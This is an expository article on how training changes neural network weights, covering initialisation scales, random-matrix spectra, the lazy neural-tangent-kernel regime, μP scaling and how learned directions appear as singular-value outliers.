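# How training changes neural network weights, and how much of their random starting structure survives

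## The random starting weights and what it would mean for their structure to survive

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, most of which are its weights. Before training, software sets every weight to a random number. Training then changes the weights in many small steps until the network does its task well. Researchers disagree about how much of the initial randomness remains after training, partly because "randomness" can refer to several different properties of the weights.

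### Layers, weights and training

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products plus a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and their weights form the layer's weight matrix W, with one row per neuron. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights. Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, write a layer's output for input x as act(Wx + b), where act is the nonlinear function and b is the list of biases. The output of one layer is the input of the next.

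Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on example data. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Using the whole data set at every step takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples each time. One pass through all the batches is an epoch. The gradient from a batch is only an estimate of the gradient over the whole data set, so chance affects every step of training as well as the starting weights.

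Adam is a refinement of SGD. For each weight, it keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradients are consistently tiny then moves about as far per step as one whose gradients are consistently large. A variant, AdamW, adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 language models that scored highest on a public index. All the optimisers their developers had disclosed were variants of Adam, AdamW or a newer method, Muon.

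### Why the starting weights are random, and how large they are

Drawing the starting weights independently at random breaks the symmetry between the neurons in a layer, so they can develop differently during training. This takes almost no extra computation. If every weight started at zero, or at any other shared value, the neurons in a layer would compute the same output, receive the same gradient and stay identical, making a thousand neurons no more useful than one. According to *A Survey on Activation Functions* (2020), early experimenters who tried equal starting values saw the weights move in groups and keep their symmetry.

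Their size matters too. Take a neuron with n inputs x and independent weights w of mean zero. Its total y is a sum of n products whose variances add, which gives the formula from which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, start:

Var(y) = n · Var(w) · E[x²]

Here E[x²] is the average squared input. If Var(w) = 1/n, the total is on average as large as the inputs. Ignoring the nonlinearity, each layer multiplies the variance by n · Var(w), so L layers multiply it by (n · Var(w))ᴸ. With a width of 1,000 and weights of standard deviation 0.01, n · Var(w) is 0.1, and 20 layers shrink the variance by a factor of 10²⁰. Gradients shrink in the same way as they travel back through the layers. For a ten-layer image model, Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer would make the gradient near the input about 17,000 times smaller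 than their own scaling would.

*Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) derived the rule n · Var(w) = 1 by treating the network as nearly linear at the start of training. The condition for signals going forward involves the number of inputs, n_in, while the condition for gradients going backward involves the number of outputs, n_out, so the paper uses a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out) as a compromise. This equals 1/n when the two widths are equal. Practitioners call this scheme Xavier initialisation, after Glorot's first name.

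ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero, which halves E[x²], so He and colleagues doubled the weight variance to 2/n (Kaiming initialisation). The difference compounds with depth. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that after 20 layers of a ReLU network of width 256, the signal's variance is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ with the Xavier scale and 1.3 with the Kaiming scale. He and colleagues found that a 30-layer network would not train from the Xavier scale, though a 22-layer one did. In a 14-layer model, the choice of scale made almost no difference to the final error (33.90% against 33.82%).

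*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the derivation needs the weight distribution to have a mean and a variance, but not to be Gaussian. A uniform distribution on the interval from −a to a, which has variance a²/3, works as well. *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) gives the Xavier scheme in both forms. In the table, N(0, v) is the Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance v, and U(−a, a) is the uniform distribution.

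| Scheme | Law for each weight | n × variance, if n_in = n_out = n |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | N(0, 1/n_in) | 1 |
| Xavier, Gaussian | N(0, 2/(n_in + n_out)) | 1 |
| Xavier, uniform | U(−a, a) with a = √(6/(n_in + n_out)) | 1 |
| Kaiming, Gaussian | N(0, 2/n_in) | 2 |
| Older uniform rule | U(−a, a) with a = 1/√n_in | 1/3 |

Glorot and Bengio set out to replace the older uniform rule because its factor of 1/3 makes gradients shrink with depth. That rule is still the default for *Linear*, the standard layer in the widely used software library PyTorch. The plain 1/n scale is also still in use. For example, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) initializes all linear layers in its LLaMA-type language models with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the input width.

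These calculations hold only at the start of training. Glorot and Bengio pointed out that once learning is under way, the weights are no longer independent of the signals that pass through them, so simple variance arithmetic stops working.

### Singular values and the Marchenko–Pastur law

A matrix acts on vectors, and its singular values describe how much it stretches them. The vectors of length one form a sphere, which the matrix turns into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The set of singular values is called the spectrum. The largest, called the spectral norm, is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, describes it equivalently as the greatest factor by which the matrix can increase the distance between two points. The Frobenius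 norm measures the matrix's overall size. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

The same change can look small in one norm and large in the other. A random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with entry variance 1/1,000 has a Frobenius norm of about 31.6 and a spectral norm of about 2. Suppose that training adds a matrix that stretches only one direction, by a factor of 5. The addition is about a sixth as large as the starting matrix in the Frobenius norm, and it moves a typical entry by 0.005, compared with that entry's original size of about 0.03. In the spectral norm, the addition is two and a half times as large as the starting matrix.

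The choice of optimiser also matters. Muon adjusts each update to a hidden layer's weight matrix so that it is about equally large in all singular directions, whereas Adam's updates can be concentrated in a few. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a shift towards Muon in large-scale pretraining and lists DeepSeek-V4 as one of the models that use it. Most of what researchers know about the spectra of trained weights may not apply to models trained with Muon, and new measurements would be needed to check.

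For a large matrix of independent entries, the spectrum is predictable. Call the larger dimension n, the smaller m, the standard deviation of the entries σ, and write s = σ√n. The Marchenko–Pastur law, in the form that Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, use for singular values ν, gives their density as

P(ν) = (n/m) · √[(ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)] / (π s² ν), for ν between ν₋ and ν₊

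with the edges ν± = s(1 ± √(m/n)), and zero outside them. For a square matrix with entry variance 1/n, s is 1 and the formula reduces to √(4 − ν²)/π, a quarter of an ellipse that starts at 0 and ends at 2. About 61% of the singular values lie below 1, so a random layer shrinks most of its principal directions. The upper edge of 2 is a convenient yardstick, but it belongs to this normalisation. With the PyTorch default the edge of a square matrix is near 1.15, and with the Kaiming scale near 2.83, before any training has taken place.

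Even in moderately sized random matrices, singular values rarely go far above the edge. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2010) gives a bound which implies that a Gaussian matrix of width 1,000, scaled so that its edge is at 2, has less than a one in a thousand chance of having a singular value above 2.13. Chance in the random starting weights therefore doesn't explain a singular value of 3 in a trained matrix.

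The law is also universal, meaning that it does not depend on the shape of the entries' distribution. Rudelson and Vershynin compare this to the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent numbers tends to a bell curve whatever their distribution. The spectrum likewise depends on sums over very many entries, in which only the mean and variance of each entry matter. A matrix whose entries are each set to +1/√n or −1/√n by a coin toss has the same limiting spectrum as a Gaussian one. Thamm and colleagues note that uniform and Gaussian starting weights have the same singular value distribution. For the largest singular value, universality also requires a finite fourth moment (the average fourth power of an entry). Without it, extreme single entries are common enough to push the largest singular value up without limit.

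Matrices with the same singular values can have quite different entries, so a spectrum that matches the Marchenko–Pastur law does not prove that the entries are Gaussian or independent.

### Four things that could survive

The histogram of a matrix's entries shows how the weight values are distributed, regardless of their positions. If it is a bell curve before training, it may still be one afterward, perhaps wider.

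Two weights are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Independence is harder to test because a single matrix provides only one sample of each pair of positions. Hirst and Ramgoolam got more samples by training the same small network 1,000 times from different random starts. With a wide matrix, one can instead treat its neurons as repeated samples.

After training, the spectrum may keep its whole Marchenko–Pastur shape, or it may keep only part of it, with a bulk of singular values inside the edges and some outliers beyond them.

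The initial draw is the specific list of random numbers a network starts with. The weights can gradually lose their resemblance to it while every statistical property of the matrix stays the same.

A matrix's histogram can survive when its spectrum does not. Suppose each row of a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian starting matrix is sorted from its smallest entry to its largest. The histogram stays the same because no number has changed, but the rows are now nearly identical and the entries are no longer independent. The matrix has one singular value of about 31.6, and the other 999 together account for less than 1% of its squared Frobenius norm. Shuffling all the entries at random would restore the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, again without changing the histogram. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, shuffle real trained matrices this way to get a baseline for measuring how far the spectrum has moved.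 Any difference between the trained and shuffled spectra must come from how the weights are arranged.

A matrix can also look untouched when training has changed it. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a student network that learns to copy a teacher network whose weights are random. If the student has the same architecture and copies the teacher perfectly, no test can tell its spectrum from pure noise, even though its weights came from training. The Marchenko–Pastur shape then comes from the teacher, and the student's own starting weights may be lost entirely. A random-looking spectrum after training is therefore not enough to show that the starting structure survived, which also requires comparing the trained matrix with the actual starting matrix.

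### The main views

One view is that the weights barely move: a sufficiently wide network can fit its data with such small changes (the lazy regime) that nearly everything about the start survives, including the particular random values drawn. Thamm and colleagues argue that most of the weight matrix stays random in trained image classifiers, and that learning shows up in a few large singular values and the corresponding singular vectors. Another view is that training makes the weights correlated but leaves them roughly Gaussian. Hirst and Ramgoolam found that one normal distribution for all entries fits well at the start and poorly after training, and they describe the trained weights with a 13-parameter Gaussian model. Martin and Hinrichs hold that in very well-trained layers the Marchenko–Pastur law gives way altogether to a heavy-tailed law, under which very large singular values are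 far more common. They hold that this law arises from correlations between the weights, whose own histogram is not heavy-tailed.

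## The view that weights barely leave their starting point

The lazy regime is possible because a wide network can have far more weights than training examples, so each weight needs to change only slightly. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) formalized this idea by proving that, under one particular scaling, an infinitely wide network trains according to a fixed rule determined by its architecture and initial variance.

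### The linear approximation and the neural tangent kernel

Write θ for the list of all weights and biases, θ⁰ for their starting values and f(x, θ) for the network's output on input x, taking a single output for simplicity. As long as the weights stay near their starting values, the output is approximately

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ⁰) + Σₚ ∂f(x, θ⁰)/∂θₚ · (θₚ − θ⁰ₚ)

The derivatives on the right are evaluated at the starting weights, so for a given input they are fixed numbers. The approximation is therefore linear in the weights, although it can still be a complicated function of the input. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) call it the linearised network in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*.

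The kernel comes from asking how training changes the output. With very small steps, gradient descent changes each weight at the rate −η Σᵢ ∂L/∂f(xᵢ) · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₚ, where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. The output on any input x changes at the rate Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · dθₚ/dt. Putting the first expression into the second gives

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) · ∂L/∂f(xᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

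The function Θ, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a correction on one input carries over to another. If Θ is large for two photographs, training the network on one also shifts its answer on the other.

This equation holds for any network, but it is hard to use. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the kernel is a sum over every parameter, changes during training, and depends on the random starting parameters. Jacot and colleagues proved that these difficulties disappear at infinite width. The kernel then converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting parameters, and stays constant throughout training. For a squared-error loss, the equation then has an explicit solution in which the training error decays exponentially.

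### Why each weight moves less in a wider network

Jacot and colleagues draw every weight from N(0, 1) and divide each neuron's total by √n. At the start this gives the same network as weights of variance 1/n, but it makes the gradients smaller. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and a single number x as its input:

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

where φ is the nonlinearity and i runs over the n neurons.

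1. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight contains the factor 1/√n. For example, ∂f/∂vᵢ is φ(uᵢx)/√n. With a learning rate that does not depend on width, a training step therefore moves each weight by an amount of order 1/√n.
2. A move of that size changes the output by about 1/√n · 1/√n = 1/n. There are 2n weights, and all of them move in the direction that reduces the loss, so their effects add up to a change of order 1 at any width. Random moves of the same size would mostly cancel and change the output by only about 1/√n.
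3. The derivatives hardly change. Since ∂f/∂vᵢ depends on uᵢ, and uᵢ has moved by about 1/√n, the derivative also changes by about that fraction, and so does the kernel. The linear approximation therefore improves as the network gets wider.

In a deeper network, a matrix between two wide layers of n units each spreads the change over n² weights, so each weight needs to move by only about 1/n of its original size. Lee and colleagues checked this by training networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The change in each matrix, measured by Frobenius norm relative to the starting matrix, fell as 1/√n for the input and output layers and as 1/n for the layers between them. They also proved that the total distance moved by all the weights together stays bounded as width grows, if the loss is squared error and the learning rate is below a threshold.

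Lee and colleagues also trained a larger model, a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its linearised version behaved much like the original. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in this regime. However, they used small learning rates and found that the approximation's error grows with the size of the data set.

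In the infinite-width limit, the whole initial distribution survives. The histogram of the weights does not change, any fixed set of weights remains independent, and every weight keeps almost exactly its starting value. The spectrum also survives, with no outliers beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge, because no singular value can move by more than the spectral norm of the change, which becomes negligible relative to that of the matrix. The network learns through a vast number of tiny, coordinated changes to its weights.

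### Output scale can make a small network lazy

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), Chizat, Oyallon and Bach argued that this behaviour comes more from a choice of scale, often an implicit one, than from the number of weights. Suppose a model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in output. The error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the movement, so after multiplication by α it is about α · (1/α)² = 1/α. With a large enough α, almost any smooth model trains lazily, even one with few parameters.

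Width keeps weights near their starting values only under certain scaling rules. For a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and an output multiplier α(n), Chizat and colleagues showed that training becomes lazy if n · α(n) grows without limit. The usual multiplier 1/√n satisfies this condition, but 1/n does not. A larger initial variance can also make training lazy, because it raises the scale of the network's output.

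Chizat and colleagues then tested whether lazy training works well in practice. On CIFAR-10, a widened version of the image model VGG-11 reached 89.7% accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. A widened residual network reached 91.0% and 56.7%. These gaps overstate the value of learning features, because the lazy models also failed to fit their training images, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on them. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which makes gradient descent extremely slow in some directions. They accept that networks with standard initialisation become lazy if they are wide enough, but argue that the ones that perform well are far from that limit.

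### A scaling that keeps feature learning at any width

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed why the usual scaling suppresses feature learning and how to prevent this. Their simplest example is a linear network with two hidden layers of width n, f = VWUx. The entries of U have variance 1, and those of W and V have variance 1/n. If one training step with learning rate η changes only W, the second hidden layer changes by −ηχ(hᵀh)Vᵀ and the output by −ηχ(hᵀh)(VVᵀ), where h = Ux is the first hidden layer and χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

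Since hᵀh is a sum of n squares, it is of order n, while VVᵀ is of order 1. The output therefore changes by about ηn, so η can be at most of order 1/n to keep the output from exploding. With η of order 1/n, the second hidden layer changes by about Vᵀ, whose entries are of order 1/√n, while the layer's entries are of order 1. In a very wide network, the output is so sensitive to the hidden layer that any learning rate small enough to keep the output stable leaves the layer practically unchanged.

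To fix this, Yang and Hu divide the output by a further √n. A learning rate that does not depend on width is then safe, and the entries of the second hidden layer change by order 1. A further adjustment lets the first layer learn as well, which gives the maximal-update parametrisation, or μP. They also proved that, for a broad family of scalings, if the output neither explodes nor stays fixed as width grows, the infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The proof covers training for a number of steps that does not grow with width. With standard initialisation and a safe learning rate, the infinitely wide network follows a fixed kernel.

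Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) derived μP more simply in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, by requiring that the spectral norms of a square hidden matrix and its updates stay constant as width grows. The table compares the two scalings for an n × n hidden matrix under plain gradient descent. It leaves out constant factors and expresses both scalings in terms of the weights that actually multiply the signals.

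| Quantity | Neural tangent scaling | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size of an entry | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Starting size of an output-layer weight | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate for the hidden matrix | 1/n | constant |
| Change in an entry, relative to its start | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Change in Frobenius norm, relative to the start | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Change in spectral norm, relative to the start | 1/√n | constant |
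| Change in the hidden layer's values, relative to the start | 1/√n | constant |

Yang and colleagues confirmed the difference on 200 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, using networks 16 to 4,096 neurons wide. Under μP, the relative change in spectral norm stayed roughly the same at every width, while under the neural tangent scaling it fell in proportion to 1/√n.

Under both scalings, individual entries of a hidden matrix thus change less as the network gets wider. μP still preserves the update's effect on the layer's inputs, because gradient updates act mainly in a few directions, which line up with those inputs. Over a fixed number of steps, a very wide hidden matrix can therefore keep its histogram and stay very close to its random initial values while the network learns new features, so a small change in the entries does not show that training is lazy. In the input and output layers,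 however, even individual weights change under μP by amounts comparable to their starting size.

The word "lazy" is disputed. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that earlier work looked only at single neurons, and that whole hidden layers do evolve even at infinite width. Much of this disagreement may come from how change is measured. If n neurons each change by 1/√n, the layer as a whole moves a distance of order 1, which does not vanish as n grows. But the layer's length is of order √n, so the change relative to that length does vanish. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that the collective change matters even though the individual changes shrink.

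### How well fixed kernels match trained networks

At infinite width a lazy network is equivalent to its fixed kernel, so one test is to compare the kernel's accuracy with a trained network's. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) made this comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. They trained the networks with a small learning rate and no weight decay. They solved the kernel equations exactly, which avoids the slow convergence that had held back the lazy models of Chizat and colleagues.

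For simple architectures, the kernel did better than the trained networks, by 58.1% to 47.8% for fully connected networks and by 66.6% to 56.7% for convolutional networks without pooling. Trained convolutional networks that average over the whole image before the final layer did better than their kernel, by 80.3% to 77.0%. This advantage of 3.3 points is much smaller than the gaps of around 30 points in the earlier experiments.

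However, two ordinary training practices, large learning rates and weight decay, each break this match, even in wide networks. Kernel regression in effect penalises distance from the starting weights, whereas weight decay pulls every weight towards zero and so tends to erase the random starting values. Weight decay combined with early stopping raised the accuracy of the convolutional networks without pooling by 10 to 15 percentage points, making them more accurate than their kernel.

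Kernels can also compete with trained networks on larger problems. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) reports 44.7% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Two trained networks had scored 43.1% and 45.4%, also without adding altered copies of the images to the training data. But similar accuracy is weak evidence about the weights, since two methods can be equally accurate while working quite differently.

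Pretraining, in which a model learns from one task before being applied to others, gives a sharper test. Yang and Hu proved that in the kernel limit pretraining is no better than a random start for a new task, because the features never change. They illustrated this with Word2Vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. In the kernel limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random, but under μP the two groups separated. The success of pretrained models in practice is therefore strong evidence that they are not lazy relative to their random start.

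### When the kernel changes during training

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues tracked the kernel directly while training a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then more slowly but at a steady rate.

To find out when the kernel became useful, they trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and trained only the approximation. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearising at the random start. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as full training. A linear approximation can describe much of training well, but only around weights already trained on the data. The gap between early linearisation and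 full training remained even at very small learning rates, so large steps alone cannot explain it.

Recent work on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, fits this pattern. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel on ten fixed inputs while training a vision transformer for 800 epochs. The kernel settled within 50 to 200 epochs and then hardly changed. The paper presents this as rapid convergence, but a lazy network's kernel would have been almost constant from the first step. Ten inputs to one image model are also limited evidence about language models.

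Theoretical results on transformers hold only under certain conditions. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives its tight bounds for nearly lazy training, and excludes both μP and training long enough for the weights to move substantially. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel of a sufficiently wide pretrained transformer stays stable during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. The starting point there is the pretrained model, so the weights could stay close to it even if pretraining had moved them far from their random values.

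## The view that most of the matrix stays random while learning adds a few directions

Under μP, a hidden matrix can change strongly in a few directions while its individual entries hardly change. The view described here is that networks usually learn features this way, with the random starting matrix keeping its Marchenko–Pastur bulk and a small number of learned directions appearing as outliers.

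### Why early updates are close to low rank

Take a layer with inputs x and totals z = Wx + b. For each training example, the backward pass through the network produces an error signal δ, a list with one number per neuron. Each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that neuron's total changed. The weight from input j to neuron i affects the loss only through neuron i's total, so its derivative is δᵢxⱼ. Averaging over a batch of B examples gives

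∂L/∂W = (1/B) · Σₖ δₖxₖᵀ

where k runs over the examples. Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same vector x. It stretches one direction and sends every perpendicular direction to zero. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so an outer product has rank one, and a batch of 32 examples gives an update of rank 32 at most, even for a 512 × 512 matrix.

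Over a whole training run, though, 100,000 batches could easily add up to a matrix of full rank. For the total change to stay close to low rank, the outer products must also resemble one another. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, showed why they do at the first step. Their network has one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x)

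and they train only the hidden weights wᵢ, keeping the output weights aᵢ fixed.

1. The output starts near zero, so the error on each example is approximately its label y.
2. Gradient descent therefore moves neuron i by an amount proportional to aᵢ times the average of y · φ′(wᵢ·x) · x over the examples.
3. The slope φ′ varies from example to example around an average μ. If μ replaces the slope, the direction of movement becomes the average of y · x, which is the same for every neuron.

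All neurons therefore move along one direction in input space, each by an amount proportional to its output weight, so the change has rank one. Ba and colleagues proved that the part left out in step 3 is small compared with the whole gradient. The ratio of their spectral norms falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples.

A network with several outputs has several error signals, so its early updates have several main directions. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon found in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) that the number of outliers in deep linear networks matches the number of outputs. By this reasoning, a ten-class image classifier should have around ten outliers.

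### When an added direction becomes visible

The simplest model of a trained matrix is W = W₀ + c · uvᵀ. Here W₀ is an n × n random matrix with entry variance 1/n, u and v are unit vectors, and c is the strength of the signal. The signal term, c · uvᵀ, maps v to cu.

Suppose n = 1024, c = 3, and every entry of u and v is either 1/32 or −1/32. The entries of W₀ have a standard deviation of 1/32, or about 0.031. The signal shifts each entry by 3/1024, or about 0.003, which is 9% of the standard deviation. The average squared entry rises by 0.9%, so a histogram of the entries would look the same as before. But the largest singular value rises from about 2 to about 3.33, far outside the Marchenko–Pastur edge.

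The figure of 3.33 comes from a theorem in Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. For a large square matrix, it gives

- a largest singular value of c + 1/c if c is above 1, and of 2 otherwise;
- a squared cosine of 1 − 1/c² between the top singular vectors and the signal's directions if c is above 1, and of 0 otherwise.

With c = 3, the squared cosine is 8/9, so the top singular vectors point within about 19 degrees of u and v.

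The threshold at c = 1 comes from the condition for an outlier to exist. Let g(z) be the average of z/(z² − ν²) over the singular values ν of W₀. An outlier can lie only at a point z that is beyond the edge and satisfies g(z) = 1/c. For a square matrix, g(z) = (z − √(z² − 4))/2, which equals 1 at the edge z = 2 and falls towards 0 as z grows. The equation therefore has a solution beyond the edge, z = c + 1/c, only when c is above 1. The random matrix already stretches some directions by nearly 2, so a weaker signal does not stand out. Mathematicians call this abrupt change the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition, after the three researchers who described it for covariance matrices in 2005.

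| Signal strength c | Shift of each entry, relative to its typical size | Rise in average squared entry | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.02% | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.9% | 3.33 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 15.6% | 2.4% | 5.2 | 0.96 |

The threshold is the same at every width, but a signal of a given strength shifts each entry less in a wider matrix. At a width of 16,384, a signal of strength 3 would move each entry by 2.3% of its typical size and still produce an outlier at 3.33. The shift also depends on how evenly the signal is spread. If u and v each had a single nonzero entry, the whole signal would fall on one weight. At a width of 1024, it would change that weight by 96 times the typical size, but for a Gaussian W₀ the outlier would still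 be at 3.33.

If the signal has several directions, each one above the threshold produces its own outlier, and the others don't visibly change the top of the spectrum. For a rectangular matrix whose entries have variance equal to one over the larger dimension, the threshold is r^(1/4), where r is the smaller dimension divided by the larger.

### What a single gradient step adds

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi assume that the signal is independent of the random matrix. A gradient is not, because the error signals and the inputs to deeper layers have all passed through the starting weights. Ba and colleagues proved that the formula for the outlier nevertheless holds after one step in their network, when the numbers of neurons, inputs and examples are all large and in fixed proportion. They draw the inputs from a Gaussian and the labels from a fixed target function with added noise. The signal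 strength is then

c = η · μ · √(β² + τ² · d/P)

where η is the learning rate, μ the average slope of the nonlinearity, β the size of the target's linear part, τ the root-mean-square size of the whole target, d the number of inputs and P the number of examples. The bulk does not change.

Only the β² term comes from the true direction of the target. The other term comes from chance patterns in a finite data set, and it grows as the data set shrinks. Suppose the target is linear with β = τ = 1. With ten times as many examples as inputs, about 91% of the signal's squared length lies along the true direction. With one tenth as many examples as inputs, the signal is about three times stronger, but only 9% of its squared length lies along that direction. A large outlier therefore shows that training has changed the matrix, but not that the network has learned something true about the task.

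Even an accurate outlier may be of limited use. Ba and colleagues fitted a new output layer on fresh data after the step. When the learning rate did not grow with width, the trained features always did better than the random ones, but they could not beat the best linear function of the raw inputs, because the step had picked up the average of y · x, which contains only the linear part of the target. A learning rate proportional to √n makes the change in the matrix as large as the starting matrix, even in the Frobenius norm, and for some targets the network then did better than the best linear function.

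Later work extended the theory to larger steps. Moniri, Lee and colleagues proved in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) that if the learning rate grows with the number of examples, a single step adds several outliers to the matrix of hidden-layer outputs, each tied to a polynomial feature of the input. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) treats the network after one large step as random features plus a spike, and reports lower test error for stronger spikes. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) splits the gradient in the same way, into an outer product and a remainder, and extends the analysis to several steps.

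### How outliers emerge over many steps

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, followed the transition through a whole training run in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A linear student with weights W learns to copy a linear teacher W* = uvᵀ from unlimited Gaussian data. Each step of gradient descent moves the student a fraction η of the way to the teacher, so that after t steps

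W = (1 − η)ᵗ · W₀ + [1 − (1 − η)ᵗ] · W*

The random part shrinks while the signal grows. Let the starting entries have variance σ²/n. For a square matrix, the outlier appears once the signal is σ times as strong as the factor (1 − η)ᵗ that multiplies W₀, which happens after

t = −ln(1 + σ) / ln(1 − η)

steps. With σ = 1, that takes about 69 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 7 at a learning rate of 0.1.

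Park and colleagues used these formulas to draw a phase diagram, with the learning rate η on one axis and 1/σ on the other, and named its regions after the phases of magnets. For a square matrix, the main boundary is at η = σ/(1 + σ).

- Below the boundary (the "disordered" phase), the signal is still hidden in the bulk after one step and emerges only later.
- Between the boundary and η = 1 (the "ferromagnetic" phase), an aligned outlier appears after the first step.
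- Above η = 1 (the "paramagnetic" regime), each step overshoots the teacher. Training still converges, with oscillations, up to η = 2 and diverges beyond that.

The boundary is at 0.09 for σ = 0.1, at 0.5 for σ = 1 and at 0.91 for σ = 10. A more random start narrows the range of learning rates that produce an outlier immediately without overshooting. For student networks with a tanh or ReLU nonlinearity, Park and colleagues could calculate the boundaries only for the first step, but in simulations these boundaries still accurately separated the regions after 75 steps.

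In this model, a learned direction emerges from a random bulk, as the view holds, but the bulk does not survive. With σ = 1, the random part has already shrunk to half its original size when the outlier appears, and it then decays to nothing because unlimited data with equal variance in every direction constrain every weight. Park and colleagues also give the update for a finite data set, which multiplies the error W* − W by the average of xxᵀ over the examples. That average is zero along any direction that no example contains, so the weights along that direction keep exactly their starting values. If there are half as many examples as inputs, this happens along half of the input directions. Where the data vary only slightly, the average is small and the random weights decay slowly. Whether the random part survives therefore depends on how much of the input space the data cover and how long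 training lasts.

Uneven data can also make an outlier temporary. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) studies a linear teacher and student whose inputs vary more in some directions than in others. An outlier aligned with the teacher may leave the bulk partway through training and later merge back into it, after which the spectrum no longer shows the teacher's direction. So a trained matrix without outliers may have had one earlier in training.

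Park and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to estimate people's ages from about 10,000 face photographs. After 300 epochs, the test error was low only for a limited range of learning rates and starting variances. In that range, the top singular vectors of the first layer spanned similar directions in networks trained from different random starts, so these directions came from the data and not from the starting weights. In the disordered region, the directions overlapped no more than random ones would. When the learning rate was somewhat too high, the leading vectors again agreed between networks, but they mostly matched the main patterns of variation in the photographs and had little to do with age, so agreement does not show that a direction is useful for the task.

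A theory of deeper networks must let the updates depend on the starting weights at every step. Lauditi and colleagues developed one by writing the trained matrix as the starting matrix plus a sum of outer products, each of which may depend on the starting matrix. They proved that if the number of outer products stays fixed as the matrix grows, the bulk keeps its Marchenko–Pastur shape and training can add only outliers. The result covers very wide nonlinear networks of any depth under μP, the scaling that preserves feature learning, when they are trained for a fixed number of steps with a fixed batch size.

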